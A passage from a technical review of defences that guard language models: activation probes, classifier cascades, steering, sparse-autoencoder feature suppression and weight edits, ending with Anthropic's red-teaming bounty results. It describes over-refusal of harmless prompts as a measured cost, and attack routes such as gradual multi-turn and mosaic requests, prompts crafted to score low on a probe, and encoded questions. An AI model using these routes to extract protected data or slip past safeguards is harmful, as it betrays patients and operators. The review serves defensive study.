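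The best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives f, the share of prompts sent to Flash, as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the cost better, because f would be about 2% if Flash cost the same to run on every prompt.

A cascade can outperform its stronger classifier because the weaker one is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. For example, if the probe confidently passes a harmless prompt that Flash would have flagged, the cascade never sends that prompt to Flash. The improvement over Flash is less certain than the saving, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data.

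Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that such gains may disappear against people who attack the cascade itself. If an attacker writes a prompt that the probe scores very low, the stronger model never examines it.

### Harmless questions on dangerous subjects

A probe could score well by recognising alarming subjects without distinguishing good reasons for raising them from bad ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes on four models with simple classifiers that use only the words in the prompt. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a set in which both kinds of prompt contain alarming words, the probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 and the best word-based classifier scored 0.73, so the probes had picked up more than vocabulary.

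Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts other researchers had written to sound dangerous. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 on it, and the word-based classifier scored 0.64. At their untuned default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same subject and in similar wording. A probe can score the harmful request higher in every pair and still be of little use if no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.6 and 0.4 for pesticides, and 0.9 and 0.7 for explosives. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both harmful requests but also the harmless one about explosives, while a threshold of 0.8 lets the harmful one about pesticides through. The measured scores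 overlapped across pairs in this way, so lowering a common threshold to catch more harmful requests could also block more harmless ones.

A larger language model does not necessarily flag fewer harmless questions. In the Gemini study, Flash flagged 14% of the harmless short questions about security, and the selected probe flagged 7%.

### A probe for personal data

Das and Fioretto built NeuroFilter to detect attempts to obtain personal data that the person asking should not have, whereas some other probes detect subjects that are dangerous whoever asks. In their insurance scenario, an assistant holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance agent. The agent may learn the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, latest hospital visit, current conditions and billing information for the claim, but nothing else about the patient. The system prompt contains this rule, so the activations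 that the probe reads can reflect both the rule and who is asking.

For single prompts, NeuroFilter is an ordinary linear probe on the prompt's last token. In longer conversations, an attacker can approach a secret through questions that each look harmless, so the probe has to account for earlier turns. Let a_t be the activations after t turns. NeuroFilter multiplies the change at each turn, a_t − a_(t−1), by learned weights w and adds up the results. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is w·(a_t − a_0). This score measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting point in a suspicious direction, whatever path it took.

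| Test | Filter | Attacks never flagged | Legitimate use blocked or spoiled | Delay added to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 76% | 381 ms |
| Single prompts | NeuroFilter | 0% | 0% | 0.055 ms |
| Conversations | Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 100% | 379 ms |
| Conversations | Firewalls built from language models | 2.5% | 100% | 2,820 ms |
| Conversations | NeuroFilter | 0% | probably 5% | 0.063 ms |

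The firewalls stopped nearly every attack but also removed details that the insurance agent was entitled to, so the assistant could no longer complete any legitimate task. Llama Guard flagged every legitimate conversation but only 35% of the attacks, possibly because legitimate agents ask for medical details openly, while attackers approach the subject gradually.

Das and Fioretto report a false positive rate of 0.05% for NeuroFilter in conversations, which is impossible with so few tests. They generated 1,600 turns in 80 conversations of 20 turns each and used half of the conversations for training. If half of the remaining 40 were legitimate, a single false alarm would give a rate of one in 20, which is 5%, or 0.05 as a decimal. An appendix does report one false positive on the insurance conversations. The published figure is therefore probably the decimal 0.05 mislabeled as a percentage.

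A false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation would be too high for a busy clinic, but one false alarm is weak evidence of the true rate. Catching all 20 attacks is also weak evidence, because a filter that missed 10% of attacks in the long run would still catch all 20 about one time in eight. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the conversations and again caught every attack within four turns, but all ten divisions used the same small collection.

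The test on single prompts has many more cases, 16,000, but the researchers made these by pairing 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles. No pair appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different patients. If the researchers split the pairs at random, the probe would have trained on practically every prompt in its test. Its perfect score may mostly reflect how well it recognises those 80 prompts.

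Das and Fioretto also tested the conversation probe on three kinds of attack that it had not trained on, aimed at the same information in the same scenario. The probe flagged all of them within seven turns, or within five at a lower threshold. An assistant can disclose a diagnosis in fewer turns than that. The lower threshold also kept one legitimate conversation flagged for longer.

The probe did less well on mosaic attacks, in which a user asks for a forbidden answer in harmless-looking parts. On a balanced test set covering many kinds of harm, its accuracy, averaged across turns, was between 87% and 89% for three models. Most operators would find that error rate unacceptable. All the parts came in one conversation, which gave the probe a chance to detect a pattern. It would not have that chance if an attacker spread the parts over separate conversations.

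NeuroFilter also has to be trained for each setting. A general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts, and the directions that NeuroFilter learned for insurance and for a second scenario, scheduling an interview, were almost unrelated. The clinic might therefore need separate probes for insurers, relatives and employers. Das and Fioretto suggest building these from reusable probes that each recognise one kind of sensitive information. In the insurance scenario, a combination of such probes reached 98% accuracy at its best layer.

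The method detects a hostile purpose in the prompt and does not examine the answer. The probe could therefore still detect requests for a reply in a simple cipher, though with smaller margins. It cannot catch cases where the assistant volunteers information nobody asked for, such as a mention of a user's counselling in a packing list, so the clinic still needs a check on the answer.

### Training a probe from a few examples

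A clinic training its own probe will have thousands of ordinary conversations but perhaps only two or three real attempts to steal records. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested what a developer should do with such imbalanced data. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model, using 1 to 150 examples of what the probe should catch.

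When the training data had up to ten examples to catch, adding many ordinary examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. At a false positive rate of 1%, the five best probes caught about 9 percentage points more spam and 3 points more dishonest answers with the extra ordinary examples. With 50 or more examples to catch, the extra ordinary ones made less difference to the spam probes. They also made these probes slightly worse at catching spam in text messages, which the probes had not trained on.

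The researchers also had a language model write new examples based on the real ones. Doubling the collection this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

The number of training examples a probe needs depends on what it has to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reduced synthetic training sets from 590 examples to 80. AUROC fell by a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful replies, but by as much as 0.21 for probes that detect whether the assistant followed its instructions. Detecting inappropriate disclosure may resemble the second task, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the purpose, and a few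 dozen examples cannot cover many combinations of the two.

Neither study trained probes to prevent forbidden disclosures. The spam experiment also trained on only 1,750 ordinary emails, while the clinic's supplier would need to measure false positive rates well below one in a thousand. A few hostile examples may be enough to train a useful probe, but the supplier still needs a large sample of ordinary traffic to set its threshold.

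### Reproducing and explaining a verdict

An operator can log a probe's score along with the threshold and the versions of the model and the probe. The probe may need retraining if the model changes. When Das and Fioretto moved probes from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions, the probes' accuracy fell in most layers.

An auditor who reruns the same model on the same text should get almost the same result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and varied the numerical precision and the number of requests processed at once. For a fixed prompt, the rounding differences were harmless. But while the model was writing, a rounding difference could change one word and then everything after it, including the probe's scores. Where the words stayed the same, only 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed. An auditor should therefore run the recorded answer through the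 model instead of asking it to write a new one.

Reproducing a linear probe's score does not explain it, because the score is a sum of thousands of products and most of the activations in it have no agreed meaning. Oldfield and colleagues can trace their probe's score to particular combinations of activations, but someone still has to work out what those combinations represent. An auditor can remove a phrase from the prompt and measure how the score changes, as with a text classifier. To do this independently, the auditor needs both the probe and the guarded model's weights, and companies seldom give outsiders either.

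Keeping the activations for later review creates its own risk, because the archive can contain the clinic's key and its patients' diagnoses in a form that no string filter would recognise. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), a probe on a small open model identified the first digit of a secret four-digit PIN with 97.8% accuracy, on PINs it had not been trained on. The model had the PIN in its prompt and had only just begun to write an answer, so finding a secret in the activations does not show that the answer will disclose it.

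## Experiments on suppressing information inside the model

A probe can detect a secret in a model's activations but does not remove it. An operator who runs the model can also change the activations so that less of the protected information reaches the answer. This is most useful for information the model memorised in training, such as patients' email addresses, because an access gate cannot withhold it.

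### Adding or removing a direction

Let h be the activations for one token at one layer. The simplest edit adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

To find the vector v, developers usually run the model on two sets of text, such as text with and without email addresses, and subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. Multiplying v by a negative coefficient α and adding the result to the activations h moves them away from email addresses. Later layers then receive the changed activations h′ instead of h.

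Projection removes a direction instead. If d is a vector of length 1, then

h′ = h − (d·h)d

The product d·h measures how much of h lies along d, so nothing along d remains after the edit.

Both edits can also remove useful information. Suppose a model has only two activations. It represents how to make a nerve agent along d = (1, 0) and how to treat someone poisoned by one along f = (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap, because d·f = 0.6. The nurse's question about treatment produces h = (6, 8), which is ten times f, so the strength of the treatment information is f·h = 10.

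Projecting out d gives h′ = (0, 8), and f·h′ = 6.4, so the model loses 36% of the treatment information, even though the nurse asked nothing about production. For activations that lie along f, the share lost is the square of the overlap, so with an overlap of 0.1, the loss would be only 1%.

Adding a fixed vector can do more damage than projection. With v = d and α = −6, the nurse's activations again become (0, 8). But the edit also changes activations with no component along d, which projection would leave unchanged. For example, it turns (0, 5) into (−6, 5), which reduces the treatment information from 4 to 0.4.

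### Steering only when a condition is met

An operator can avoid some of this damage by steering only suspicious requests. Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses a classifier's score c(h) and a threshold θ:

h′ = h + αv if c(h) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

The condition works like a probe and can make the same mistakes, but if it wrongly flags the nurse's question, she gets an altered answer instead of a refusal.

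Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, adjust the size of the edit to the activations. They train a small neural network b to give positive values for activations from safe answers and negative values for those from unsafe ones. When b falls below zero, the system corrects the change from the previous token's activations to the current ones. Let u₀ = h_t − h_(t−1) be the original change and u the corrected one. The method picks the u closest to u₀ that satisfies

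∇b·u + αb ≥ 0

Here ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and a larger α gives a stronger correction. With a single network b, the solution is

u = u₀ + max(0, −(∇b·u₀ + αb)) ∇b / ‖∇b‖²

If the activations are already moving towards safety fast enough, the second term is zero and the edit changes nothing. The mathematical guarantee depends on b having learned correctly what is unsafe. Because a formula gives the correction directly, the steering step runs 58 to 79 times faster than SaP, an earlier method that searches for each correction by gradient descent. These figures do not measure the delay relative to an unguarded model.

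### Turning down chosen features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate overlapping concepts before anyone edits them. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features z, keeps only the largest few, and rebuilds the activations from those:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b

In these equations b is a fixed vector, and training adjusts it along with the two matrices so that ĥ is close to h. To suppress feature i, the operator scales it down and rebuilds the activations from the altered list:

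z′_i = (1 − a)z_i

At a = 1 the feature is off, and above 1 its sign reverses.

In the two-dimensional example, an SAE that had learned both directions could represent the nurse's activations as ten units of treatment and none of production. Switching off the production feature would then leave her activations unchanged. This only works if the SAE's features match the concepts the operator has in mind.

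Rebuilding the activations also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. An operator can avoid this by subtracting only the unwanted feature's contribution from the original activations, h′ = h − a z_i w_i, where w_i is feature i's direction.

### Training the model to divert harmful text

Developers can also build suppression into the weights. Zou and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, called circuit breakers, in 2024. They trained a copy of a model on harmful and ordinary text together and compared its activations with the original's. For harmful text the training penalty was

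max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty pushed the new activations away from the old direction. For ordinary text, the penalty was the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖, which kept the activations as they were. If the model later starts a harmful answer, its activations no longer lead to the rest of that answer, and the text tends to break down. The method adds no computation when the model runs.

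Circuit breakers target broad classes of harmful content. Two studies from 2025 are more relevant to the clinic's problem because they tried to suppress particular items a model had memorised.

### Memorised email addresses

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, on the Enron emails, a public collection of real company correspondence. They then tried to extract the email addresses of 3,300 people, using four fixed prompts per person (13,200 in total). Gemma gave the correct address for 5.15% of the prompts, or about 680.

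To choose where to intervene, the researchers trained a probe on each layer to detect whether text contained email addresses. The probe on layer 9 was the most accurate, at 94.7%, though every probe scored above 91%. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 9 and ranked the features by how strongly they responded to email addresses. They then either switched off the top features or steered the features away from email addresses. The table gives results for Gemma, with accuracy averaged over three sets of general-knowledge and science questions.

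| Intervention | Prompts that leaked the address | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% |
| 1,000 SAE features switched off | 0.03% | 58.3% |
| 2,000 SAE features switched off | 0.01% | 58.1% |
| 2,000 ordinary activations switched off, no SAE | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Steering along selected SAE features | 0.00% | 58.2% |
| The same steering without the SAE | 0.03% | 58.1% |

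Llama leaked 2.92% of addresses with the sparse autoencoder in place and no features switched off. Switching off 2,000 features reduced this to zero, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.6%.

The SAE helped with ablation but hardly at all with steering. It made the results worse when the steering vector was the difference between average activations. At a steering strength that stopped every leak with or without the SAE, Gemma's accuracy was 56.6% with it and 57.3% without.

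The accuracy tests may also miss a lot of damage. Gemma 2 2B has only 2,304 activations per token at each layer, so switching off 2,000 of them removes most of what that layer passes on for the token. Yet accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The edit applied only to the last token at each step, which may have limited its effect on questions that the model had already processed.

The steering vectors come from the difference between text with email addresses and text without them, so they may suppress email addresses in general. That would be a problem for a clinic's assistant that has to give patients the email address of the appointments desk. None of the three tests required the model to write an email address, so they did not check for this effect.

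Frikha and colleagues counted a leak only when the model produced the expected address, and they did not adapt the prompts to the defence. An attacker could ask for the address in another form or in parts, which this count would miss. The researchers also did not measure delay. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, the SAE's encoder adds about 6% to Gemma's computation for each token. Adding a steering vector directly takes one addition per activation, which is negligible.

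### Memorised chip designs

Engineers describe digital circuits in code, and two very different descriptions can produce the same circuit. A model can therefore reveal a design without copying any of its code. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 circuit descriptions and treated 300 of them as proprietary, although all came from public sources.

The researchers compared the average SAE features for 100 of the proprietary designs with those for 100 designs the model had not trained on. They found 275 features, about 0.15% of the total, whose averages differed by more than a threshold. But the proprietary designs were mostly specialised circuits such as cryptographic cores, so some of these features may respond to a type of circuit rather than to memorised designs.

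Turning the features down made the model's code up to 80% less similar to the protected designs. The share of code that worked correctly fell from 42% to 36%, compared with 24% before fine-tuning. The paper does not give the strength used for the 36% figure, and the effect on quality varied greatly with strength:

| Type of circuit | Features turned down | Strength a | Reduction in similarity | Quality (out of 10) |
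|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational logic | 60 | 0.9 | 10% | 7.7 |
| Combinational logic | 60 | 1.5 | 90% | 4.0 |
| Counters | 20 | 0.7 | 40% | 7.4 |
| Counters | 20 | 0.9 | 80% | 6.1 |
| Routing | 20 | 1.3 | 80% | 7.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's average quality score was 6.4. For logic circuits and counters, the strongest settings in the table reduced quality below that level. A company that needed that much suppression might do better to use the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the protected designs. Several of the largest reductions also required a strength above 1, which reverses features instead of switching them off.

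Similarity is also a poor substitute for a leak rate. Mashnoor and colleagues calculate it from nine kinds of information about the code, including naming style and syntax, so the score can fall simply because the code is broken. They do not report how many of the 300 designs the model reproduced before or after the edit.

The paper reports that suppression learned on one type of circuit kept 78% to 85% of its effect on others, but the table it cites does not support this. The table lists a "transfer rate" between 0.12% and 0.15%, which appears to be the number of transferred features divided by the total number of features. It omits the columns for suppression because, according to the caption, every value in them was zero.

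An adaptive version of the method estimates how likely each prompt is to trigger memorised text and uses that estimate to set the starting suppression strength. It then generates answers at increasing strengths until quality drops sharply, and returns the one with the highest quality score. Because this selection does not account for similarity to the protected designs, it may favour an answer generated with little suppression. Generating several answers also multiplies the computation required, but the researchers did not measure the delay or test the method against people trying to get around it.

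### Whether the chosen features caused the leak

Neither study compared its chosen features with random ones. A large enough change to the activations in any direction can disrupt a model's text, including any secrets in it, so a drop in leaks does not prove that the operator found the features responsible for them.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, ran this comparison on a problem much like the clinic's. They fine-tuned three models with eight or nine billion parameters on invented clinical notes, each ending with a patient's name, number, telephone number and email address. They then trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal data.

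For each combination, the researchers chose the SAE feature that most reduced the probability of the correct data for ten patients. They tested it on 50 other patients, using nine prompt formats. The edit subtracted twice the feature's contribution (a = 2 in the scaling formula). As a control, they moved the activations the same distance in a random direction.

In 17 of the 36 cases, the edit reduced the average log-probability of the protected tokens by at least 0.3. In 14 of those, the protected tokens also fell by the required amount in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Only one edit had at least five times the effect of the random push on both measures, so researchers who looked only at log-probability might count too many edits as successes.

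In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, for example, the chosen feature reduced the log-probability of patients' names by 2.8 per token, and the random push reduced it by 7.5. To check whether a random direction was unusually disruptive, the researchers also tried 20 other directions from the same SAE. All 20 suppressed the names more than the chosen feature did.

In seven of the 36 cases, the edit made the protected data more accessible on at least one measure. At one layer of Qwen3 8B, it roughly tripled the typical probability of each token in patients' email addresses, even though the researchers had picked the feature because editing it lowered that probability for the first ten patients.

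The successful edit suppressed names in Llama 3.1 8B. None of 20 other SAE directions had a comparable effect, and the model's scores on three tests did not fall. Two less selective edits did serious damage, as these results on 200 questions per test show:

| Edit to suppress names | PubMedQA | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle layer (selective) | 31.0% → 32.0% | 45.5% → 46.5% | 61.0% → 61.5% |
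| Qwen, middle layer | 28.5% → 16.5% | 57.0% → 23.5% | 71.5% → 48.5% |
| Gemma, middle layer | 47.5% → 33.5% | 60.5% → 34.5% | 67.5% → 45.0% |

MedQA's medical exam questions have four options, so Qwen ended up scoring about as well as guessing. An operator who checked only whether names had become less likely would have approved the assistant without noticing that it could no longer answer medical questions.

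The researchers also chose features by how often they were active just before the personal data, without using probability. By their test, 146 of these 150 features had effects indistinguishable from a random change. Choosing and judging features by the same measure is therefore not the only cause of the problem.

This does not overturn the low leak rates in *PrivacyScalpel*. Lee and colleagues describe reduced log-probability as the standard test in this field, but Frikha and colleagues counted the addresses that were actually leaked. They also suppressed up to 5,000 features at once, while the later experiments changed one at a time. The model lost little accuracy, which is some evidence against general damage, but they would need random controls and tests with legitimate addresses to show that the edit affected only the protected data.

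### Whether the data can still come out

A selective edit can still leave the data recoverable. The successful edit to Llama reduced the average log-probability of a name by 1.06 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 0.35. If a name has four tokens and the model originally gave each a probability of 90%, the chance of writing the whole name falls from 66% to about 1%. Someone who asked 100 times, with independent results, would still have about a 60% chance of getting the name at least once.

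The ranking measure, which sums the base-2 logarithm of each token's rank, also changed little. The edit raised the total for a name by about 1.5, roughly the same as one token falling from first place to third while the others stay where they were.

Lee and colleagues did not try to extract any data, and they describe their measures as diagnostics, not privacy guarantees. The measures cover only the exact string, so a model that is less likely to write a protected text exactly may still write a close variant, as in the experiments on string filters. To test whether the edit protects the data, an operator would have to count successful extractions by people who know about the edit and can change their approach.

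### What steering does to unrelated answers

Most steering experiments test general behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses, rather than whether a particular fact stays hidden. They are still useful for estimating side effects, because the same kind of edit can make unrelated answers worse whatever its purpose.

Bas and Novak (2025, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of famous scientists. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the answers out of 100. Steering worked slightly better than a simple instruction for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but not supply the specific knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie.

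That explanation may be right, but the experiment only tested eliciting knowledge, so it does not show whether steering can suppress a particular fact.

Steering had large side effects. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with about 80 with instructions, and average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, which probably included strengths that no operator would choose. As strength increased, expression of the target behaviour usually peaked at a low or moderate level and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. An operator therefore cannot rely on increasing the strength when steering is not working.

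Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, fixed the strength of each steering method in advance, as an operator would have to, and then tested it under changing conditions. A method had to pass three gates:

- On ordinary prompts, it had to produce the target behaviour reliably and clearly more often than the unsteered model.
- It could reduce accuracy on unrelated tests by at most two percentage points.
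- It had to keep at least 80% of its effectiveness in the worst of several stress tests, which reworded, reformatted or encoded the prompts.

For refusal, the researchers applied this standard to two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first of the three gates, although some had a real effect. On Llama 2 7B, both methods raised the average probability of the refusing option from 65% to 77%, a gain of 12 percentage points when 15 were required.

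The effect on other abilities depended heavily on how the researchers calculated the steering vector. In the refusal test on Llama 2 7B, a vector calculated from the difference between average activations raised accuracy on unrelated tests by 1.5 points, while one from a trained classifier lowered it by 11.3 points. A third method, which uses the main direction of variation in the activations, lowered reading comprehension by an average of 20 points across eight behaviours. It also made Llama 2 7B slightly less likely to refuse.

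Encoding the questions reduced the probability of the target answer to about 50%, the same as guessing between two options. Models this small may not have been able to read the encoded questions, so the drop does not necessarily mean that steering failed. The stress tests were also fixed, not adapted to a particular steering method. The models only chose between given options, so the benchmark did not test whether they would disclose anything in free text.

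### Choosing a less damaging edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects by choosing the edit more carefully. For any useful direction f, they measure the unwanted change from h to x as f·(x − h). In the two-dimensional example, projection changed the treatment information by −3.6. Squaring this and averaging over all the other directions gives the collateral damage:

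(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ

Nobody has a complete list of a model's useful directions, so the researchers estimate Σ from the activations that ordinary text produces. This gives more weight to directions that the model uses often or strongly. Their method, COAST, scales all activations to length 1 and requires the activation x to have a fixed component along d. It then searches for the activation that meets these conditions with the least damage. If activations had only two dimensions, there would be at most two candidates, but they have thousands, so there are many.

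In tests on Qwen2.5 14B, collateral damage correlated with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with coefficients stronger than −0.9. At equal steering success, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition. It gained very little over Slerp, a simpler method that also preserves the length of the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, average success was 52.1% for COAST and 51.7% for Slerp, and accuracy was 65.7% and 66.0%. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving length, and little from the estimate of Σ.

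COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with an unsteered model. In these tests, steering succeeded when the model answered a harmful request, which is the opposite of what a safeguard should do. The results show that steering can do less damage, but not that COAST can withhold information.

### Conditional steering against edited weights

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested their method, a permanent edit to a model's weights, against three main alternatives for making models refuse more: steering that is always on, CAST, and a simpler weight edit. They used six models and five kinds of prompt (crime, hate, health, law and sexual content), which gave 30 settings.

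To make their own edit, the researchers find the parts of the model that matter most for refusing, which contain less than 5% of its parameters. The simpler edit skips this search and lets all the weights of the same type change. They train two copies of the model on harmful prompts and let only those parts change. One copy learns to refuse and the other to comply. If θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the resulting weights, the edited model is

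θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

These are the ranges across the 30 settings:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0% to 64.6% | 0.4% to 1.4% |
| Steering always on | 39.4% to 92.4% | 22.2% to 68.0% |
| The researchers' own weight edit | 14.2% to 92.8% | 0.6% to 12.8% |

Constant steering is unsuitable for a clinic because even at its best it refused more than a fifth of harmless prompts. CAST was inconsistent. With Gemma 2 9B, it refused 90.2% of hateful prompts but also 20.4% of harmless ones. With Llama 3.2 3B, it refused only 0.6% of harmless prompts on sexual content, but its condition rarely triggered and it refused only 9.8% of the harmful ones.

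The researchers' own edit was usually more selective. On crime prompts, Gemma 3 4B refused 90.8% of harmful prompts and 2.8% of harmless ones with this edit, compared with 90.2% and 68.0% with constant steering. Searching for the right parts to edit could make a large difference. On crime prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 15.4% of harmless prompts with the simpler edit and 2.6% with the researchers' own, while refusing about 85% of harmful ones with either. The researchers chose the strength of their edit for each setting to limit refusals of harmless prompts to 10% or 15%, depending on the subject. They also tried to compare methods at similar rates of harmful refusal, but this was not always possible. In one health setting, the model refused only 14.2% of harmful prompts with the edit, but never fewer than 39.4% with constant steering.

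In the one case where Llama 3.1 8B was edited to refuse requests about crime, its other abilities changed little. Its MMLU score rose from 63.1% to 64.1%, and its mathematics score fell from 84.4% to 83.2%. The edit adds no delay, because the operator runs the new weights in place of the old ones.

All of these figures measure how often models declined to answer in general. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test whether the models could still disclose a particular fact. A model that refuses more often may still have the forbidden information in its weights, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can obtain it.

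With conditional steering, the operator can at least log each time the steering took effect. To find out what a weight edit changed, an auditor needs both versions of the model and must compare several answers from each, since a single pair may differ by chance.

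## Red-teaming and live traffic: classifiers and probes in production

The experiments so far mostly used prompts that researchers had written or collected in advance. A deployed safeguard also faces attackers who change their approach after each failure, and far more users who mean no harm. Anthropic has published figures on both groups for four versions of its safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

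### The system of January 2026

The newest of the four protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe how its parts fit together. The system uses the cascade that they had tested on recorded attacks, with a linear probe screening every exchange and an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examining the suspicious ones. For those, the system combines the two logits into a final score:

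z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives the nurse's question about organophosphates a score of +2, which alone would mean an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or about 33%. The probe can also outweigh the classifier. If a disguised attack gets −1 from the classifier but +5 from the probe, the final score is 2.3, or about 91%.

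In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the clinic's supplier would see 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals in its million exchanges. The second stage therefore clears more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalates. This lets Anthropic set a low threshold for the probe and catch more attacks, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but does not cause a refusal.

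The table compares the four systems. The vulnerabilities are those that paid red-teamers found.

| System | Model protected | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
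| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. In the third system, a small text classifier read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The fourth system replaces it with a probe that uses almost no computation, which reduces the total from 27.8 to 6.4. It also sends 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of about 10%, which reduces the total further to the published 3.5.

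The cascade accounts for the smaller part of the earlier drop in compute from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham's team also updated the larger classifier and made the software around it more efficient, and the updated classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. Adding the small classifier in front of it cut compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, estimates that using the system to protect Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to the computation. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the classifier would need the same amount of computation. These figures don't measure how long a user waits.

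### What red-teamers had to achieve

Anthropic gave each participant access to a protected model and eight target questions about these weapons. Participants had to find one strategy that would work across the questions. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

The researchers graded attackers' answers against those of a model without safeguards. For each question, language models listed the important details in the unguarded model's answers, then checked how many appeared in an attacker's answer. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions.

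The rate in the table divides the number of successful strategies by all the queries red-teamers sent while looking for them, so it is not a bypass rate. A strategy that extracted five detailed answers would count as zero, even if one of those answers was dangerous by itself. The query total excludes participants for whom the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since some people might have joined the programme just to use the model.

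The requirement for detail matters because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. The researchers applied two attacks, of the kind that had worked against the oldest system, to questions from a difficult multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive unreliable instructions, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could degrade the answers less.

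### One vulnerability against thirteen

The published rates are too uncertain to show that the newest system is harder to break than the oldest. The newest system's rate is just over a quarter of the oldest's, but it is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which overlaps the oldest system's interval of 0.010 to 0.032, based on 13 in 695,000. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the newest would still have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the exchange classifier, whose rate was half the oldest system's.

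Even these calculations assume that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed, whereas a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while refining one idea.

Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the third system. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, with their grading lists. It stopped charging participants' queries against a limited credit, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for strategies that worked on every question and less for narrower ones. The practice questions should have helped attackers, so the low rates of the last two systems may understate their advantage over the first two. The lower rewards for narrow attacks may have caused the rates to overstate that advantage, because a strategy that answers six questions counts as serious but became less profitable to report.

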